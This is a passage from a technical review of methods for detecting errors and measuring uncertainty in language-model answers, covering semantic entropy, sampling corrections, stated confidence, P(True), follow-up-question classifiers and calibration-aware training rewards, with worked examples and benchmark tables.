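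The paper's best detection method uses this distinction. It estimates which source applies and strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question accordingly. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best output-side score for Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary probe and 0.79 for the new method. The advantage of an ordinary probe can be tiny. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Mistral 7B's probe and its best token-probability score both reached 0.87, while the new method reached 0.93. The choice of probe can therefore matter as much as access to the activations.

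Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested more directly whether a model's own activations contain information that another model's lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model that read the same question. The two kinds of probe did about equally well over whole datasets, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with one model retrieving facts that the other has not stored. There was no consistent advantage in mathematics at any layer.

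## The case that repeated sampling reveals the uncertainty

Probes need activations, which commercial APIs do not return. Some researchers argue that a user can do without activations because a model's uncertainty also appears in its answers. A model that has stored the answer to a question should give that answer most of the probability. If it has not stored the answer, the probability spreads over several plausible answers, and asking again is likely to produce a different one. Each call samples one answer from this distribution, so a user can measure the spread by repeating the question and comparing the answers.

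The argument covers one kind of error, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method does not detect wrong answers that the model repeats every time.

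### How to compute semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Comparing exact strings would exaggerate the spread, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would count as three answers.

1. Ask the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. To compare two answers, ask an entailment model whether the first implies the second, given the question, and whether the second implies the first. If both hold, the answers have the same meaning.
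3. Put the first answer in a group. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if it matches none.
4. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers, and compute the entropy of these shares.

The entailment model can be a small classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Ten answers require from 9 comparisons if they all agree to 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions.

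Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into groups of six, three and one.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.90** |

The result is 0.90 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over strings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether they named three cities or ten.

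The original version of the method weights each group by the probabilities of the answers in it:

P(c) = Σ p(s) over answers s in group c / Σ p(s) over all sampled answers

This requires access to log-probabilities. The version in the table, discrete semantic entropy, uses only counts, so it also works with a model that returns only text, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Grouping introduces errors of its own. For example, Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

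### The founding test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. Six open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each answered all five sets in single sentences. For each question, the researchers graded one answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 and measured the spread of ten more generated at a temperature of 1.

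| Method | Average AUROC | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | ten answers and their log-probabilities |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 | ten answers, one log-probability, some labelled answers |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 | ten answers and their log-probabilities |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 | activations and 400 labelled answers |

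The discrete version of semantic entropy, which doesn't use log-probabilities, performed about as well as the full version. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Most of its advantage over plain entropy comes from ignoring differences in wording.

The comparison with the probe is weaker evidence because the probe read only the final hidden state, and Orgad and colleagues later showed that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. When Obeso and colleagues compared better probes with semantic entropy, the probes usually won. But semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, whereas the original probe did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

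The team also tried the discrete version on GPT-4, which at the time returned neither probabilities nor activations. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from them as true or false. Because one version of a biography might describe a person's family and the next their career, the researchers tested each claim separately. They had a language model write questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three times, and computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true.

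### Checking long answers sentence by sentence

An earlier method for long answers skips the questions and compares whole texts. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) sampled 20 further passages for each passage they wanted to check. In the most accurate version of their method, they gave a language model one sentence of the original with each new passage in turn and asked whether the passage supported the sentence. A "yes" counted as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average over the 20 passages. A version that needs less compute uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each passage is to contradict the sentence. The simplest version finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the samples.

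They tested these scores on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting those sentences. Random guessing would score 0.73. The table also gives the correlation between each method's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores.

| Method | Sentences with errors | Correlation for passages |
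|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.73 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (best score) | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Token probabilities from another model, LLaMA 30B (best score) | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 0.93 | 0.78 |

On this test, a method that needs only text did better than the model's token probabilities. The researchers also ran a harder test, finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented. The best SelfCheckGPT score on this harder test was 0.53, compared with 0.39 for token probabilities and 0.30 for guessing. When the researchers compared the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the passage correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so checking against a reliable source still worked better than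 checking the model's consistency.

The method requires many model calls. A passage averages eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples means generating the 20 samples and making 160 judgements. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, however, and the correlation was still 0.76 with four.

A true detail that the other passages leave out can look like an invented one. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues argue that sampling cannot score individual claims because the sampled texts may diverge too far. SelfCheckGPT's results on sentences suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for texts with content as predictable as that of short biographies. Farquhar and colleagues avoid most of the problem by turning each claim into questions.

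### Distances instead of groups

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Other scores measure how different they are. For ten answers, an entailment model fills in a 10 × 10 table, where each entry is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly one answer implies another. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats most sampling methods as different ways to summarise this table. The simplest is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average entry.

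Suppose the entailment model gives only zeros and ones. The two scores then compare as follows.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five "1998", five "1 October 1998" | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Five "Canberra", five "Sydney" | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Six "Canberra", three "Sydney", one "Melbourne" | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to answers that sometimes leave out part of a date as to answers split between two conflicting cities. The mean pairwise distance is half as large for the dates, because it is lower when one answer implies the other, even if the reverse is not true. More elaborate scores treat the table as a network of answers and measure how close it is to splitting into separate clusters.

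In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that this matters more as models write longer sentences, since two long answers seldom match exactly. Their replacement uses the similarity of each pair of answers, so it accounts for variation within groups and distance between them. It outperformed semantic entropy with two models on question answering, summarisation and translation. Xue and colleagues found that the best existing scores are already close to the limit of what can be learned from such a table.

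Semantic entropy and the mean pairwise distance measure uncertainty about the question, not about the particular answer the user received. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. In the example of the three cities, the entropy is 0.90 whether the user received "Canberra" or "Melbourne". A score for one answer can be computed by averaging its distance from the samples. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) calls this average dissimilarity, and in the example it is 0.4 for "Canberra", 0.7 for "Sydney" and 0.9 for "Melbourne". A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs a score for that answer.

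### What ten samples can miss

Ten answers are a small sample from a distribution the user cannot see. If the model gives some answer with probability p, the chance that n independent calls all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten calls would miss an answer that the model gives 5% of the time with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Complete agreement between samples is also limited evidence of certainty. If the model gives its most likely answer with probability q, the chance of seeing it n times in a row is qⁿ. When q is 0.74, the chance of seeing it in all ten of ten calls is about 5%. After ten identical answers, a user can say with 95% confidence only that the alternatives have a combined probability of at most 26%.

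| Calls | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.05 | Upper limit on alternatives if all calls agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

A user needs 59 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer with a probability of 0.05. At the earlier estimate of 10 cents per response for GPT-6 Astra, those calls cost $5.90 per question.

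Missing answers also push the entropy estimate down. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers, its true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00, but ten calls can return at most ten different answers, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. The bias exists in milder cases too, and *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) notes that no entropy estimator is free of bias in general. The bias is largest where the model has many possible answers, so it compresses the differences among the most uncertain questions, whereas a constant bias would not affect the ranking of questions.

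### Correcting for unseen answers

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small sample. A standard remedy is the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning as f₁/n, where n is the number of answers sampled and f₁ is the number whose meaning appeared only once. In the three-cities example, only "Melbourne" appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10.

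The correction of Chao and Shen, two statisticians, uses this figure to adjust the entropy. It multiplies every share by the estimated coverage, here 0.9, and then gives extra weight to rare meanings to make up for similar ones that the sample missed:

H = −Σ p̃ ln p̃ / (1 − (1 − p̃)ⁿ), where p̃ = (1 − f₁/n) p

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability p̃ appears at least once in n calls. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected entropy is 1.06 instead of 0.90.

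In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues measured the bias with five models. They treated the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers as the true value and tried to estimate it from ten answers without using probabilities. Their own correction combines the Good–Turing estimate with a count of meanings taken from the table of entailment scores. The figures below are mean squared errors for Llama 3.1 8B. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, some with as many as 15 correct answers.

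| Dataset | No correction | Chao–Shen | McCabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

Their correction had the smallest error for all five models on every dataset. McCabe and Huang later developed another method, which searches for a missing probability consistent with the sample. In simulations with ten draws, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than draws.

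None of these corrections helps when all ten answers agree. No meaning has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability is zero, and the equation that McCabe and Huang solve also gives zero. The corrected entropy therefore stays at zero, even though other meanings could still have a total probability of 26%. The corrections work best on questions that already look uncertain.

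A more accurate estimate of entropy may not be the best detector of errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked methods by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. An estimate of the number of distinct meanings did better than every version of semantic entropy, including the one that uses token probabilities. The method of Nguyen and colleagues came sixth. In the later study by McCabe and Huang, a variant of their estimator came third, so entropy remains competitive. The number of possible meanings may be a better guide because it depends less on exactly how often each meaning occurs, which is hard to estimate from ten answers.

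Users with log-probabilities can account for unseen answers more directly. In *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) add up the probabilities of the different answers they have seen and subtract the total from 1 to get the uncertainty score. In their example, the model answers "vatican" with a probability of 0.48 and "vatican city" with 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for everything unseen. The calculation must include the probability that the model stops after "vatican", because otherwise the figure for "vatican" would also cover "vatican city".

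They tested this on 500 trivia questions with Falcon 40B. The score worked about as well as an entropy over wordings and needed only one answer, whereas the entropy scores depended on the number of samples. Because the score measures unseen wordings rather than unseen meanings, part of the 0.20 could belong to other ways of naming the Vatican.

Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most likely partial answers at each step and produces a list of different answers with their probabilities. When they drew ten random answers to trivia questions from a small model, 30% to 50% of the shorter answers were repeats. Beam search avoids repeats and improved the accuracy of several sampling-based scores. A user who sees only the text cannot run beam search and needs the repeats, because counting them is the only way to estimate how likely an answer is.

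Much of the other recent work also requires access to more than text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 overview, describes one method that adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. Another method turns the groups of answers into a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each option. A user with access only to text could imitate the second method by asking the multiple-choice question repeatedly, but this would take more calls.

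### Why spread should track correctness

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why the spread of a base model's answers should predict whether they are correct. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. They sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence, which would be 0.6 for the three cities. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.6, the largest group is right about 60% of the time.

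Suppose that a model is not calibrated, and that its largest group is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. A simple change would then improve its predictions. It could multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by a constant factor, and rescale everything so that the group's total falls to 0.6:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) · e^τ if z is in the largest group, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) otherwise

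With τ = −0.44, the part of the training loss that depends on the choice between the largest group and the rest falls from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment, with τ chosen separately for each level of confidence, can reduce its loss.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. The model does not have to identify which meaning is correct.

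More than 650 experiments support the conjecture. They covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Small models gave more wrong answers, but their answers also varied more. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so it does not predict good calibration on sets like TruthfulQA that target common misconceptions.

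A perfectly calibrated score can still rank answers poorly, as Score Z did in the earlier example. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, its AUROC is only 0.74. The AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured could therefore be close to the highest that spread can achieve on some sets of questions.

### How later training and reasoning disturb it

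Commercial models get more training after they learn to predict text, and much of it rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. A model can then earn more reward by always giving its best guess than by varying its answers in proportion to their chance of being right, so the argument about training loss no longer applies.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was much worse calibrated. Across the study, models with such training were typically overconfident, meaning their answers agreed with each other more often than they were right.

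Another reason step-by-step reasoning disturbs calibration is that a model that has to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so it doesn't meet the condition for calibration. The team tested this by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models for which this prediction was hard to learn were also worse calibrated.

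The share of samples that agree on an answer can understate or overstate the chance that the answer is right. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%, so the models were underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones. An answer with 70% agreement could therefore be nearly certain on one type of question and doubtful on another.

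The strongest commercial models have had this later training and also reason before answering, so users cannot treat the largest group's share of the samples as a probability. The ranking of questions may still be useful. All six models in the main test by Farquhar and colleagues were instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy reached 0.79 on them. But those models answered in one sentence without long reasoning, so the figure may not hold for a reasoning model. If samples agree too little on easy questions and too much on hard ones, a set that mixes the two will be harder to rank.

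### What a fixed temperature does

Most published studies measure spread at a temperature of 1 and grade an answer sampled at a temperature close to zero. Users of OpenAI's newest models cannot set the temperature. The spread they measure is comparable to the studies' only if the provider samples at a temperature of 1, because any other value changes every score. The table shows these changes for the three cities, assuming that each answer is a single token.

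| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.783 | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| Sydney | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| Melbourne | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.193 |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Chance that ten answers all agree | 8.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

At a temperature of 0.5, a model that was perfectly calibrated at 1 would appear 78% confident in an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Rare answers also become harder to find. The chance that ten calls miss "Melbourne" rises from 35% to 80%.

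A hidden top_p setting can remove an answer entirely. With top_p at 0.9, the service keeps "Canberra" and "Sydney", whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and never returns "Melbourne" however often the user asks. Farquhar and colleagues used this value and found that their results were not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. That is some reason to trust the ranking of questions by uncertainty, but the samples still omit answers and the probabilities estimated from them are still miscalibrated.

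A user can work around part of the problem by taking an answer from the largest group of sampled answers that agree, instead of the low-temperature answer. They can also collect questions with known answers, measure how often the largest group is right at each level of agreement, and use those rates instead of the raw shares. The rates hold only if the questions and the model's settings stay similar, and a provider can change the sampling settings without visibly changing the API.

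## The case that the model can be asked how sure it is

Some researchers argue that a user can learn more about a model's uncertainty, with fewer calls, by asking the model directly than by sampling. When a user follows an answer with "How likely is it that this is correct?", the model processes the new question together with the original question and answer. Through attention, it can draw on the same activations from those earlier tokens that a probe would read. If the model uses them, its reply contains some of the information missing from the answer.

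When asked how sure it is, a model might not use whatever internal information it has about whether its answer is correct. Its training text includes many people saying how sure they are, and a model could learn to write "90%" after any answer that sounds right. The number would then depend on how the answer sounds and be weak evidence of whether it is true.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, a doubt that came up during it may be missing from a later call, because the visible conversation contains only the answer. A user can avoid this by asking for the answer and a confidence score in the same response, so that the model writes the score while its reasoning is still in context.

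### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. This stated confidence takes one call and needs only text. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed early results. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence.

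Models also tend to use very few numbers when they state their confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to choose one of ten confidence bands for each answer on TriviaQA. It chose the band around 85% or the one around 95% for more than 80% of its answers, although only 72% of its answers were right. Because so many answers get the same confidence rating, a user cannot tell which of the confident ones to check.

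Asking for several candidate answers helps. In one version, the model lists candidates and "None of the above", and gives each a probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model has to lower one to raise another. A reply might give Canberra 0.62, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05 and "None of the above" 0.08.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests both prompts on four models. The table shows the results averaged over three sets of questions with free-form answers.

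| Model | One number: AUROC | One number: calibration error | Several candidates: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

The calibration error falls by a factor of seven from the weakest model to the strongest, while the AUROC hardly changes. Wang and Zhang suggest that much of the better calibration comes from higher accuracy. A model that says 95% every time, like Score Z in the earlier example, is well calibrated if it is right 95% of the time. GPT-5-mini came close to this on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. It was right 96% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.68. Today's strongest models are well ahead of GPT-5-mini, and their higher accuracy could make their stated confidence look even better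 calibrated without making it more useful for finding errors.

### Asking whether the answer is true

The model can also be asked a yes-or-no question: whether its answer is true. The probability that it replies "True" is called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. P(True) was the best output-side score in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues. A text-only user can only estimate it, by repeating the question and calculating the share of "True" replies.

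This share is a coarse measure. Ten calls can give only eleven different scores. An answer with a P(True) of 0.98 gets ten replies of "True" in a row 82% of the time, and an answer with a P(True) of 0.90 does so 35% of the time, so the two often tie. A low temperature makes ties more common. With only two possible replies, a temperature T changes the probability p to

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

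At T = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.988, and ten calls all return "True" 88% of the time. The resulting probability always rises with p, so a hidden temperature never reverses which of two answers has the higher underlying probability, but it increases the number of calls a user needs to see the difference. If the model reasons before each reply, the share of "True" replies measures how often its reasoning ends in "True", which may differ from the probability it would give without reasoning.

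P(True) also scores each answer separately, so a model can give high scores to several incompatible answers. In the Volvo B58 example, Gemma gave both "Volvo" and "BMW" a P(True) above 0.9. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model choose between its own answers.

1. Generate the answer to be scored at a temperature of zero, and sample eight more.
2. Group the answers by meaning with an entailment model.
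3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option per group, plus "None of the above".
4. Read the probability the model gives to the option containing the original answer.

If all the answers fall into one group, the only choices are that answer and "None of the above", and the method is much like P(True). The table compares the two methods on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: P(True) | TriviaQA: choice | Natural Questions: P(True) | Natural Questions: choice |
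|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The AUROC of P(True) ranges from 0.61 to 0.89 across the seven models tested, while having the model choose between answers gives 0.82 to 0.94. If answers with the same meaning aren't grouped, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability, and the AUROC falls by 0.02 to 0.11. Two extra samples were enough for results competitive with those of other methods that used up to sixteen.

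Cao and colleagues list the need for logits as a limitation. One could instead call the model repeatedly and count its choices. With eight extra samples and twenty votes, this would take 29 calls, including the original answer. The study doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by counting.

### Asking many follow-up questions

Instead of relying on one well-chosen question, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, ask about fifty and let a classifier work out what the replies mean. Typical questions are "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote forty of them. For a question x and an answer a, the reply to follow-up question j gives one number,

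zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, follow-up j)

The researchers collect these numbers for answers they have already marked right or wrong, then fit a logistic regression as they would for a probe, using the fifty or so numbers in place of the thousands in an activation vector. No single reply has to be honest or well calibrated, because the regression learns how much weight to give each one. A question is equally useful whether the model says "yes" to it more often when its original answer was right or when it was wrong.

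The table compares the method with a classifier on the model's hidden state at the last token and with the best other score that uses neither activations nor the full set of logits. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and the task in DHate is to decide whether a post is hateful.

| Model and dataset | Follow-up questions | Hidden state | Best other score |
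|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B, SQuAD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B, DHate | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 0.68 | – | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQuAD | 0.71 | – | 0.74 |

On the open-weight models, follow-up questions worked much better than the hidden state when the answers were free-form. The activations did not necessarily hold less information, since the model computes its replies from them. The hidden-state classifier read only a single vector at the last token, where Orgad and colleagues found that probes can perform poorly. A follow-up question also makes the model do further computation on everything it has read, whereas a linear probe can use only what is already linearly encoded in one vector. On hate speech, where the classifier had to separate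 right from wrong answers in a yes-or-no task, the hidden state gave perfect results and the follow-up questions did far worse.

The results for commercial models, which matter more to a text-only user, were much weaker. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the method scored 0.68 to 0.71 on free-form questions, usually slightly below at least one alternative. With GPT-4o-mini, it did better on school mathematics (0.73) and programming problems (0.79), where the alternatives were close to guessing, with none above 0.56.

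Without log-probabilities, a user has to replace each zⱼ with the share of "yes" in k replies. Sam and colleagues proved that the regression's weights then approach their ideal values at a rate of

O(1/√n + √n/k)

where n is the number of labelled answers. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data. The second reflects noise in the inputs, which biases a regression, and more labelled answers do not remove it unless k grows faster than √n. In a trial with GPT-3.5, sampled replies cost less than 0.02 of AUROC. However, the trial used HaluEval, on which the method reached only 0.59 with exact probabilities, so there was little to lose.

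Fifty questions with ten replies each would take 500 calls per answer. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that comes to $2.50 even if each reply uses only 100 tokens, including reasoning. Fewer questions may give most of the benefit. Llama 3 8B reached about 0.90 on SQuAD with five to ten questions.

The classifier transferred fairly well. Trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, it scored 0.90, while the hidden-state classifier scored 0.49. A classifier trained on replies from Llama 3 8B scored 0.83 on the 70B model. A classifier trained on activations could not be transferred this way because the two models' vectors have different lengths.

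In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences. The model's replies still helped predict whether its answer was right, though usually less well. The replies therefore carry information about the model's state without being reports on it.

### Reasoning before the report

A reasoning model's working can show that an answer doesn't fit or that another is possible. Yoon and colleagues tested whether this makes stated confidence more reliable. They compared six open-weight reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with versions that do not reason at length. Every model answered the question, assessed its confidence and then chose a band, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

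| Models compared on TriviaQA | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, without long reasoning | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1, with long reasoning | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5, without | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, with | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| EXAONE 3.5, without | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE Deep, with | 0.104 | 0.763 |

The published figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, are identical on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. The true count could therefore differ somewhat from 33, but the other models show the same trend.

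Higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). The three exceptions to the improvement were all on multiple-choice questions. A model that does not find its own answer among the options has an obvious reason to be less confident, and the models without long reasoning used this clue to lower their stated confidence from 95% to 85%.

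The team edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which part of it helps, then asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Working that the model saw | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
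| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Thinking about the question mattered much more than thinking about confidence. Keeping only the reasoning steps that led straight to the answer made calibration slightly worse than with no reasoning, presumably because one-sided reasoning reads like a proof. Models that do not normally reason at length also improved when their prompt included three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait," at the end did not reliably help.

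A user who sees only the text can benefit from this even if the provider hides the reasoning, because the model states its confidence after it has reasoned. However, the reasoning models still seldom gave a confidence below 55%, so they were more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

### Training a model to report its confidence

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts as well:

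R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has an even chance of being right, the model earns 0.25 on average by stating 0.5 and about 0.05 by stating 0.95.

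Some other scoring rules would encourage honest confidence but bad answers. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the expected reward when the model states p honestly.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
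| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a model could score higher on a hard question by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs, so uncertainty was often justified.

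| Source of the confidence score | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Maths: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Stated, after ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Probe on that model's last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
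| Stated, after the new reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

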